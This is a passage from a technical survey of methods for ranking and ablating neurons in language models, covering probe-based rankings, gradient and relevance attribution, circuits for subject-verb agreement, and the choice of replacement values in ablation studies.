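Memorisation is a particular problem for judging rankings, because a probe may do well with almost any neurons. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, trained part-of-speech probes on small sets of BERT's neurons. Accuracy was 92% with 100 randomly chosen neurons, 96% with the top 100 from the probeless ranking, and 98% with the top 100 from a ridge probe's ranking.

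### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Before Antverg and Belinkov's study, researchers usually judged a ranking by giving its top neurons to the same probe that had produced it. The study identifies two pitfalls in this practice. One is that the resulting accuracy depends on the quality of both the ranking and the probe.

To separate the effect of the ranking from that of the probe, Antverg and Belinkov combined every ranking with every probe. They used multilingual BERT, nine languages including Arabic and Turkish, and 13 grammatical attributes such as gender, tense and case. Pairing each language with the attributes it has, at layers 2, 7 and 12, gave 156 configurations. For each one they compared seven rankings: linear, Gaussian and probeless, the reverse of each, and a random order. They gave the top neurons of each ranking, up to 150 of the 768, to both a linear and a Gaussian probe.

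In almost half of the configurations, the results looked as they should. The proper rankings beat the random one, and the random one beat the reversed ones, whichever probe was used. The others fell into two groups:

- In some configurations, the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own best neurons. Most of the part-of-speech configurations were of this kind.
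- In others, the Gaussian probe did so badly that the linear probe beat it using random or reversed rankings. Here few or none of the informative neurons had bell-shaped activations.

The difference came mostly from the probes, but someone following the usual practice would have concluded that the Gaussian ranking was much better in the first group and the linear ranking much better in the second. Once it had enough neurons, the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear one in every configuration, so part of its high accuracy came from memorising words. Memorising helps most with parts of speech, where many labels cover a small, fixed set of words, such as pronouns.

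Comparing the rankings under the same probe gave different results. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it used few neurons, but worse when it used more. The probeless ranking was usually behind both. The Gaussian ranking's greedy search considers each neuron individually, but it covers a shrinking fraction of the possible sets as they get larger. It also misses informative neurons whose activations don't follow a bell-shaped distribution.

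Fan and colleagues tried to avoid probes by measuring how much six ranking methods agreed. On parts of speech in BERT, the probeless ranking agreed most with the others, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.27 between sets of top neurons. The Gaussian ranking had the lowest overlap, at 0.09, compared with 0.02 for random selection. Agreement is only indirect evidence of quality, because several methods can share the same bias.

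### Encoded information that the model may not use

The other pitfall is to assume that a model uses whatever a probe can read from its activations. To test whether it does, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons in experiments on English, Spanish and French, and counted how often this changed only the intended attribute of the model's predictions.

Setting neurons to zero did little to change the model's predictions. In most configurations, the researchers could zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, with no effect. When errors appeared, they were mostly common words such as "and", and later meaningless punctuation. The choice of ranking made no clear difference, and reversed rankings sometimes did better than the original ones.

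The researchers then tried shifting each neuron towards the value typical of the other label, a method they called translation:

```
new activation = old activation
                 + α * (mean under the new label - mean under the old label)
```

The factor α falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked. Shifting neurons had a much larger effect than zeroing them. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons made 49% of predictions wrong, while zeroing the same 50 made only 1% wrong, and none of those errors changed only the gender. The table shows some results for layer 12. Each cell gives the share of predictions that changed as intended when adding more neurons stopped helping, and the number of neurons at that point.

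| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

The probeless ranking, usually the weakest when tested with probes, had the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer. The linear ranking had the highest rate in the other five, and the Gaussian ranking in none. The results were closer in XLM-R, another multilingual model, where the probeless ranking was highest in 11 combinations and the linear ranking in eight, with five ties.

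Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the probeless ranking tends to select neurons that the model uses, but larger shifts are a simpler explanation for at least part of its lead. The intervention moves each neuron by the difference between its means under the two labels, and the probeless ranking sorts neurons by that same difference. For an attribute with two labels, no other choice of the same number of neurons can move the activations further in total. In the invented example, the probeless ranking puts C first, and shifting C would move it by 1.5 times α. Shifting A, the better indicator of gender, would move it by only 1.2 times α. Larger shifts would also explain why the probeless ranking caused more unintended errors than the others.

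The linear ranking may have benefited from the same effect, because in most configurations it shared more neurons with the probeless ranking than the Gaussian ranking did. The study therefore gives stronger evidence for the first pitfall than for the second. It shows that success with a probe doesn't predict success in an intervention, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from what the model uses. Comparing the rankings using shifts of the same total size would help settle this.

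### Rankings of this kind in current research

Researchers still rank neurons with labelled data, now usually the MLP neurons of much larger models. They often do this to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear probe with an L1 penalty to tell true answers from false ones in six models. The probe typically kept fewer than one neuron in a thousand. In Llama-3.1-8B, it kept only about ten neurons and recognised false answers to trivia questions with 70% accuracy, against 56% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. But on questions about things that don't exist, the *H-Neurons* probe did worse than the random-neuron probe, at 43% against 51%.

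A probe can detect errors even if the neurons it selects aren't special. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B, a smaller Google model, with three sets of questions. The probes again detected false answers, but 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons that the probe had left out. When the researchers replaced the L1 penalty with L2 and took the same number of top neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection reappeared. The elastic net was meant to reduce this arbitrariness. Zeroing the nine neurons selected on one set of trivia questions lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when random neurons in the same layers were zeroed. The effect was small, and accuracy fell when it would have had to rise for switching off these neurons to reduce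 hallucinations.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a study of four models answering medical questions, is the clearest recent case of the second pitfall. It shows how easily an analyst can read a signal without being able to control the behaviour. Probes on a single layer detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86, and probes on 500 random neurons from the same layer did almost as well. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is guessing. Yet steering the selected neurons changed the models' answers hardly more than steering random ones, and none of 16 comparisons between targeted steering and controls was statistically significant. Some of these comparisons included fewer than 50 false answers, and the interventions covered one layer at a time, so other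 kinds of intervention may still work.

Other researchers use these rankings to describe where a model encodes a kind of information. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used a lasso probe to select neurons that indicate whether a sentence is grammatical, and found them in many layers but concentrated in the last. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) scores each neuron separately by sorting sentences by the neuron's activation and counting how many of those about a given concept rank near the top. Scoring every neuron has an advantage over reading a sparse probe's weights. When Knauer and colleagues tested ConceptTracer, sparse probes missed the neurons most specialised for a single concept.

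The difference of means is also a quick way to choose which neurons to probe. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) used it to shortlist neurons before training probes to find the single neuron that best predicts a label. For MLP neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best neuron on the shortlist reached an AUROC of 0.82, the same as the best neuron found by training a probe on every neuron.

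## Ranking neurons by their effect on the output

Other scores measure how much each neuron affects what the model predicts. Most don't need labelled words, but the user first has to reduce the model's output to a single number, called the target.

### Choosing the target

A language model outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so there are many possible targets. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) lists several common ones, including the probability of the correct next token, the loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) and the difference between the log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect token, which equals their logit difference.

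The choice of target can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after "The nurse said that". Take two invented neurons. P raises the logits of both pronouns by 0.5, while Q raises "she" by 0.2 and lowers "he" by 0.2. Ablating them has these effects:

| Target | Ablating P | Ablating Q |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, "he" minus "she" | No change | +0.4 |
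| Probability of "she" | −7.3 points | −3.4 points |
| Loss if the next word is "he" | +0.39 | −0.23 |

P makes both pronouns more likely, so it has the larger effect on the probability of "she" but none on the logit difference. A fairness team that ranked neurons by the probability of "she" would put P first, although P has nothing to do with gender. Ablating P increases the loss on "he" and ablating Q reduces it, but a tool that sorts by absolute value doesn't distinguish between the two effects.

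A logit difference suits a question about two words, but it depends on the alternative the user picks. Kramár and colleagues used the log-probability of one correct token instead, partly because a prompt may have several plausible continuations. For questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest logits. This requires no alternative answer, but a neuron that raised every logit equally would score highly without changing any probability. Eswar and colleagues looked for the parts of a model behind refusals by comparing a refusal score between matched harmful and harmless prompts, because they expected a single prompt to reveal mostly parts that process prompts in general.

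With several prompts, the user must also decide how to combine the scores. If a neuron makes "she" more likely in half of the prompts and "he" more likely in the other half, its average effect may be zero. Taking absolute values before averaging avoids this, but the result no longer shows the direction of the effect. A neuron that responds to only one name can have a large effect in one prompt and still have a low average.

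### Activation size and output weights

The cheapest scores use only recorded activations and, in some cases, the weights. Here a is a neuron's activation and v its output vector:

```
mean activation   = average of |a| over the chosen texts
contribution size = average of |a| * length of v
```

One forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) gives these scores for every neuron on a text. Mean activation depends on the neuron's arbitrary scale. Multiplying it by the length of v removes this dependence, because the product is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Wanda, a related score from research on shrinking models, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input.

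None of these formulas includes the target, so for a given set of texts, the ranking is the same whether the user is studying pronouns or verb agreement. A neuron can also add a long vector that later layers barely use or that another neuron cancels. Zhang and colleagues describe magnitude scores as a way to select candidates for further analysis. Even that use needs care, because an audit by Eswar and colleagues, covered in a later section, found activation-based scores far worse than gradient-based ones at identifying parts that a model can do without.

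### Ablating each neuron in turn

The most direct score is the difference that ablation makes to the target:

```
score = target in the original run - target with a set to 0
```

A user can choose a value other than zero, and the next section covers that choice. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, so each prompt needs 458,752 forward passes, which would take about two and a half hours at 50 passes per second. For 300 prompts, they would take about a month. Testing each neuron separately at every token position multiplies the number of passes by the number of tokens in the prompt. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

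They also tested ways to estimate these effects with less computation. One is to intervene on many random groups of neurons, then compare the average effect of the groups that contain a given neuron with that of the groups that don't. Every run provides information about every neuron, but the estimate is accurate only if the neurons' individual effects are roughly additive. Another is to test fixed blocks of neurons and search inside the blocks with large effects, although a block may look unimportant because it contains neurons with large, opposite effects that cancel out.

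Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, reduced the computation needed by replacing many examples with one. They ran GPT-2 Large on 2,000 hateful sentences, averaged the vectors from its last layer, and fed this average back in as a single input. They could then test the effect of zeroing each neuron with one run, instead of the 2,000 that the usual method would have needed. Each neuron's score was the total absolute change in the log-probabilities of a list of hateful words, so the score doesn't distinguish neurons that promote those words from neurons that suppress them.

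The method has two further weaknesses. The first layer never normally receives an average of last-layer vectors, so neurons may behave differently than they do on real text. Kavuri and colleagues also sent the altered layer's output straight to the final step that produces the logits, skipping the layers in between, so they measured only a neuron's direct effect on the output. In "The nurse said that", a neuron that acts on the word "nurse" has no direct effect on the choice of pronoun, because the model makes that choice at the last token and an attention block must first carry the neuron's contribution there.

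### Gradient times activation

A gradient is the rate at which the target changes when an activation changes slightly. If the target depended on the activation in a straight line, setting the activation to zero would lower the target by exactly the activation times the gradient. This product therefore estimates the effect of zero ablation:

```
score = a * d(target)/da
```

Multiplying the gradient by a − b instead estimates the effect of replacing the activation a with another value b. The method is called attribution patching when b comes from a contrasting prompt, such as "The man said that".

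After one forward pass, a single backward pass computes the gradient of the target with respect to every activation. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so scoring all the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, while ablating them one at a time takes 458,752. Attribution patching needs one more forward pass, for the contrasting prompt.

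Some tools rank neurons by the size of the gradient alone, which measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in the neuron's activation. An inactive neuron contributes nothing to the current output, so its gradient times its activation is zero, but its gradient may still be large. The gradient may therefore be useful to someone who wants to switch a neuron on, but finding the cause of the current output requires the product. The product also doesn't depend on the neuron's scale. If the activation is ten times larger and the output vector ten times shorter, the gradient is ten times smaller and the product is unchanged.

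The estimate can fail because the model isn't linear. The gradient is zero where the target doesn't respond to small changes in an activation, although a large change might still have an effect. Kramár and colleagues found many such errors in attention heads. They also found that the estimate can fail when a neuron's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

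To correct for cancellation, Kramár and colleagues recomputed the gradients once for each layer, blocking the path through that layer, and averaged the absolute scores. This takes 32 additional backward passes for a model with 32 layers. On a prompt about Barcelona and Spain, the correction greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that the ordinary gradient had missed in Pythia-12B, an open research model. It helped less on sets of many prompts, because the cancellation tends to vary from one prompt to the next. They recommend the ordinary gradient for scoring neurons over many prompts.

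The researchers first use the gradient to shortlist neurons, then intervene on each one separately. Checking 1,000 neurons takes 1,000 runs and shows which effects the gradient overestimated. It doesn't catch neurons left off the shortlist because the gradient underestimated their effects. To account for these, the researchers intervene on random groups of the remaining neurons and use the results to calculate an upper bound on the largest effect they are likely to have missed.

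### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid relying on the gradient at a single point. The method moves activations from a baseline, such as zero, to their actual values in small steps, and averages the gradients along the way:

```
score = (a - b) * average of d(target)/da on the path from b to a
```

The original method scores a network's inputs rather than its neurons. It moves all the inputs together, and their scores add up to the total change in the target. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, and Eswar and colleagues used 16. More steps give a more accurate average but take more compute.

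Applying integrated gradients to neurons requires choosing what to move, and Arora and colleagues describe several versions. Conductance moves the network's inputs and, at each step, multiplies a neuron's gradient by the change in its activation. IG-inputs also moves the inputs, but it averages the gradients over the steps and then multiplies by the overall change in activation. If a neuron's activation rises along the path and returns to its starting value, its IG-inputs score is zero, but its conductance may not be.

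A third version, IG-activations, moves the neurons' activations directly. Moving each neuron alone, as the formula specifies, would take about 4.6 million forward and backward passes per prompt for Llama-3.1-8B with ten steps. To reduce the computation, software has to move many neurons in the same run, which can change the scores. Two tools that both offer "integrated gradients" may therefore produce different rankings. The target can vary as well. For example, integrated gap gradients use the gap between a model's predictions for two social groups (see the section on social bias).

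### Relevance propagation and RelP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of the target and distributes it backwards through the network. Each unit passes its share to the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a unit's sum, they receive 75% and 25% of that unit's share.

For many networks, this gives nothing new. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that if all the activation functions consist of straight-line segments, basic LRP is the same as multiplying the gradient by the input. Newer versions differ because they have special rules for other operations. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use such rules to replace the gradient in attribution patching:

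```
score = (a - b) * ρ
```

Here ρ is the gradient of the target after treating some parts of the model's computation as constants:

| Operation | RelP's rule |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the number that divides the vector as constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constant |
| Swish | Treat the ratio of output to input as constant |
| Product of two factors in a gated neuron | Halve the gradient |

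The last rule halves the gradients to prevent double counting. If an output is p × q, multiplying each factor by its full gradient gives p × q twice, so the scores add up to twice the output. RelP doesn't change the model's forward pass and needs only one backward pass, as an ordinary gradient does.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the model should predict "Mary". On 100 pairs of prompts, they compared its scores with the measured effects of replacing parts of the model's computation. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for ordinary gradients. However, they summed the scores over the dimensions of each block's output, so this result doesn't show how well RelP ranks individual neurons. The improvement over ordinary gradients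 was smaller for attention blocks.

Ordinary gradients did much better in another comparison. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on five tasks from a benchmark for finding the important connections between a model's attention heads and MLP blocks. On Llama 3.1, RelP and a method based on ordinary gradients had the same average error, 0.08. RelP's advantage evidently depends on the task and on the units it scores.

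Because RelP treats attention weights as constant, its score leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing which earlier words an attention head reads. Developers also have to choose suitable rules for each new model design, while using an ordinary gradient requires no such rules.

### Two neurons that can replace each other

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of the following kind to show how importance scores can fail. Suppose the output is min(1, a1 + a2), the sum of two activations, capped at 1. If both activations are 1, their sum is 2 but the output is 1.

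Ablating either neuron lowers the sum to 1 and leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is also zero, because the sum stays above 1 when either activation changes slightly. But ablating both neurons lowers the output to 0.

With integrated gradients, the result depends on the path. If both activations rise from 0 to 1 together, the output grows during the first half of the path and then stays constant. The gradient is 1 and then 0, so each neuron scores 0.5. (A ten-step approximation may give 0.4, because one step falls exactly where the output stops growing.) If a1 rises while a2 stays at 1, the sum goes from 1 to 2 but the output doesn't change, so a1 scores 0.

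RelP's result depends on how the network computes the minimum. If a single operation takes an input of 2 and outputs 1, treating the ratio of output to input as constant gives each neuron a score of 0.5. But a network can also compute the minimum as 1 − max(0, 1 − a1 − a2). The max operation then has an input of −1 and an output of 0, so the ratio is 0 and both neurons score 0.

The table shows what a user would learn from each score, assuming both output vectors have length 1. It also shows the compute needed to score every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B on one prompt.

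| Score | Each neuron's score | What it tells the user | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 1 | Both neurons are active | 1 forward pass |
| Activation times output-vector length | 1 | Both write equally to the stream | 1 forward pass |
| Single ablation | 0 | The output survives without either one | 458,752 forward passes |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | Small changes to either have no effect | 1 forward, 1 backward |
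| Integrated gradients, moved together | 0.5 | The two share the output equally | 10 forward, 10 backward |
| Integrated gradients, moved alone | 0 | Neither matters while the other is active | About 4.6 million of each |
| RelP | 0.5 or 0 | Depends on how the network computes the minimum | 1 forward, 1 backward |

A score of 0.5 shows that the neurons matter together, but a user might wrongly expect ablating one to halve the output. A score of 0 matches the effect of ablating one, but might lead a user to conclude that it's safe to ablate both. Single ablations suit someone who wants to remove one neuron, but finding all the neurons behind a behaviour also requires ablating groups. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, so testing every pair isn't practical. The user can instead ablate a group of high-scoring neurons together and compare the result with the sum of their separate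 effects.

### Small sets of neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested whether they could use these scores to find a small set of neurons that accounts for a whole behaviour. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B using four types of sentence, including short ones such as "The parents are" and ones with a second noun between the subject and the verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars have".

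For each type, the researchers computed scores on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, using the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms as the target. They treated the same neuron at different token positions as separate units. They kept the highest-scoring units as a circuit, a set of units meant to account for the behaviour, and tested it on 40 new pairs.

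The test has two parts. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit works normally and all the other units are fixed at their average activations. Completeness measures how much remains when the circuit itself is fixed and the other units work normally:

```
m(S)  = logit difference when only the units in S work normally
all   = every unit
none  = no units

faithfulness = (m(circuit)             - m(none)) / (m(all) - m(none))
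completeness = (m(all but the circuit) - m(none)) / (m(all) - m(none))
```

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. For example, suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model and 0.2 with all units fixed. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and the other units alone give 0.4, its faithfulness is about 0.95 and its completeness about 0.05.

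The example with two interchangeable neurons shows why both measures are necessary. With zero ablation, a circuit containing only the first neuron has a perfect faithfulness of 1, because that neuron produces the full output on its own. Its completeness is also 1, the worst possible value here, because the second neuron can do the same. Only a circuit with both neurons scores well on both measures.

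When the researchers used integrated gradients, they found that circuits of MLP activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP output dimensions, as mentioned earlier. The activations' scores varied more widely and had more extreme values, so fewer units were needed to reach the same total. The highest-scoring activations were also spread more evenly over the layers, while the highest-scoring output dimensions were mostly in the last two.

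The researchers then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which needed one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is less than 0.05% of the model's MLP neurons, even if each neuron is counted only once across all token positions.

#### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Researchers had generally expected circuits made of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to be much smaller than circuits made of neurons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found this in Pythia-70M, a very small model. About 100 SAE features accounted for most of its performance on subject-verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons were needed for half of it. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons of this kind used the dimensions of the MLP blocks' outputs as "neurons". This choice of unit may explain much of the gap, although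 the models also differed greatly in size.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with features from publicly available SAEs. When they used integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Using RelP instead eliminated this difference for SAEs trained on MLP outputs. They found similar results in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

When neuron and SAE circuits are equally small, neurons are more practical because they don't require training or storing an additional network. An SAE also reproduces the model's activations only approximately, and the remaining error can affect the output without belonging to any feature. In the comparison, an SAE circuit could include this error as a unit if the error's score was high enough.

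The circuits stayed small without matched sentence pairs. When the researchers computed scores from single sentences with zero as the baseline, MLP activations again gave the smallest circuits among the neuron-like units, and RelP needed fewer of these activations than integrated gradients did. This matters for behaviours where nobody knows how to write a suitable contrasting prompt.

#### What the neurons in a circuit mean

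A small circuit doesn't show that each of its neurons has a clear meaning. Faithfulness and completeness are properties of the whole circuit, so it can pass both tests even if many of its neurons respond to several unrelated things. The 200 neurons also didn't produce the output alone, since the attention blocks still ran and the other neurons still contributed their average activations.

The researchers studied what the neurons respond to in a 500-unit circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", using descriptions that a language model had written earlier from texts that strongly activated each neuron. Some descriptions fit the task, such as the one for neuron 11075 in layer 31, which mentions third-person plural pronouns like "they". Other descriptions, including one about Chinese names, have no obvious connection with grammatical number.

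A neuron can be relevant to a task even if its automatic description is poor. The highest-scoring neuron at the subject was number 12056 in layer 19. Its automatic description mentions the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") for positive activations and references to objects or concepts for negative ones. The researchers read the texts themselves and found that its negative activations mark plural subjects in English, such as "they". The neuron also responds to verb forms in Spanish and Portuguese, so calling it an English plural neuron would be misleading.

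In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues looked more closely at the roles of particular neurons, using the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers manually picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", in ways that matched the groups' supposed roles. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

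The clearest evidence about a single neuron concerns neuron 8079 in layer 23, which belongs to the "say a capital" group. The researchers scaled its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about state capitals. In most cases, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that the neuron helps the model get from a state to its capital, but the experiment doesn't show what it does in other kinds of text. The researchers left 234 of the 257 selected neurons out of their explanation, and they acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

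## Ablating and scaling activations

To ablate a neuron, the user has to choose a number to replace its activation, because the down-projection needs a number from every neuron. The choice can completely change the result, because the user is asking a different question with each number.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4.1 on half of a set of job-title prompts and 3.9 on the other half, and the neuron adds three times its activation to the model's score for "she". On a prompt where the activation is 4.1, the neuron adds 12.3, and zero ablation lowers the score by that amount. Mean ablation replaces 4.1 with the average, 4.0, and lowers the score by only 0.3. The neuron adds at least 11.7 on every prompt, so zero ablation mostly removes a constant offset, which mean ablation leaves in place.

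Both results are correct. Someone who plans to delete the neuron needs the 12.3 figure, while someone who wants to know how the model tells nurses from carpenters needs the 0.3 figure. Mean ablation raises the score by 0.3 where the activation is 3.9, so the changes from mean ablation cancel out over the whole set unless the user averages their absolute values.

### Six replacement values

The table applies the main types of ablation to a prompt where the neuron's activation is 4.1.

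| Ablation | Replacement value | Question it answers | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Does the model need any of the neuron's output? | −12.3 |
| Mean | The neuron's average over a set of texts | Does the model need the variation between these texts? | −0.3 |
| Resample | Its activation on another text, picked at random | What happens if the value comes from the wrong text? | 0 or −0.6 |
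| Counterfactual | Its activation on a matched prompt that differs in one relevant detail | Does the neuron carry this particular difference? | −0.6 |
| Peak | Its most common activation | What happens if the neuron stays at its usual level? | 0 or −0.6 |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest average loss | How well can the model do with any constant here? | −0.3 |

The counterfactual result is based on an assumed activation of 3.9 on the matched prompt. The peak could be either value, because both are equally common. The optimal constant is 4.0 if the loss is the squared change in the score.

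For mean ablation, the user also has to choose which texts to average over. Averaging over job-title prompts keeps whatever those prompts have in common, such as the prediction that a pronoun comes next, while averaging over general web text removes much of that too.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example from a tiny transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its attention heads depends on information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation therefore leaves this information intact, and the connection that carries it seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the connection essential. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods based on resampling against a list of connections that zero ablation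 would require, and the methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the list that matched resampling, all three methods found exactly the connections on it.

### Deleting information and inserting misleading information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways an ablation can damage a model's predictions. It can delete information the model needs, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The replacement value may make the model process the text as if it were a different text, or it may conflict with the information in other neurons and produce activations that never arose in training.

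They illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs, each with its own correct label, and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, the model's best prediction gives each label a probability of 50%, and its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the replacement value comes from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and its loss is infinite. The first result is the right one for measuring how much information the component carried, but resampling often gives the second.

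Li and Janson therefore propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage. They measure damage by how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original model's, averaged over the texts for a task. It follows from the definition that no other constant gives a lower loss:

```
L(x, a)  = loss on text x when the neuron is set to a
g(a)     = average of L(x, a) over all texts x

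loss with zero ablation      = g(0)
loss with mean ablation      = g(m), where m is the average activation
loss with resample ablation  = average of g(a) over the random draws of a
loss with optimal ablation   = g(a*), where a* makes g as small as possible
```

Zero and the mean are both constants, so g(a*) can't be higher than g(0) or g(m). In resample ablation, the drawn value is independent of the current text, so averaging over texts and draws is the same as averaging g over the possible draws. Every value of g is at least g(a*), so this average is too.

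In the example with activations of 3.9 and 4.1, the average squared change in the score is 144.09 with zero ablation, 0.18 with resampling and 0.09 with the mean. Here the mean is the optimal constant because the score changes linearly with the activation. Real models aren't linear, so the mean and the optimal constant usually differ.

The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the current text and may still carry useful information about it. The proof also applies only to the texts and the loss used to choose the constant. Li and Janson approximate the best constant by starting from the mean and improving it with gradient descent.

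"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compares the methods on every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to choose between two names. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of that from zero ablation, 18% of that from resampling, 33% of that from mean ablation and 89% of that from counterfactual ablation. These components output whole vectors, which gives the optimisation many numbers to adjust. The advantage of optimal ablation may be smaller for a neuron, which outputs a single number.

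Li and Janson attribute all of the extra loss under the other constant or random replacements to spoofing. This depends on what counts as a component's contribution. By their definition, losing the constant offset of 12 in the example isn't a loss of information, because the offset is the same for every text, but the model may still depend on it. On a narrow set of prompts, the optimal constant can even supply the answer. If the model nearly always continues with "she", a constant that makes "she" more likely will give a low loss, and the neuron will look unimportant. A low loss shows only that a constant can replace the neuron on these texts, and the neuron may still affect the output.

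### Which replacement does the least damage

Early evidence favoured setting ablated units to zero rather than to their mean. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ablated more and more units in an 11-layer network that classifies small photographs. Setting the units to their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that these units output zero whenever their input is negative, so later layers may receive zero often and the mean only rarely.

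Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, could not reproduce this result in general using simpler networks that classify images of handwritten digits and clothing. In networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, replacing activations with zero did less damage than replacing them with the mean. This makes sense, because dropout trains later layers to cope with zeros. Li and Janson argue that a network trained with dropout can treat a zero as a sign that a component carries no information. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights instead, the mean was sometimes less harmful.

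In language models, zero ablation has often been more damaging than mean ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to reduce GPT-2 small to the parts it needs to complete acronyms. With zero ablation, the researchers could shrink the model by at most about 20% before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they made it 33% smaller, keeping only two attention heads and all the MLP blocks, and it still answered every validation example correctly. They suggest that zeroing a component is more likely than mean ablation to give later layers inputs outside their normal range.

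The most extreme difference involves a few enormous values in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values of around 2,500 in LLaMA2-7B, where a typical value is about 0.2. These values hardly change from one text to another. The researchers altered at most four of them in one layer:

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tests |
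|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. The massive activations are constant offsets like the one in the invented example, but the model can't work without them. They are entries of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons, so the result doesn't show that zeroing four neurons would normally break a model.

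The choice between zero and mean ablation matters much less where average activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most responsive to grammatical errors and compared the drops in accuracy under the two methods. The correlation between these drops was at least 0.988 in Llama, Mistral and three other models. It was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations were often well away from zero. However, the researchers describe calculating the mean over all units in all layers. Such an average can be close to zero even if many individual units have large averages that cancel out, so the high correlations may not hold when each neuron's activation is replaced with its own mean.

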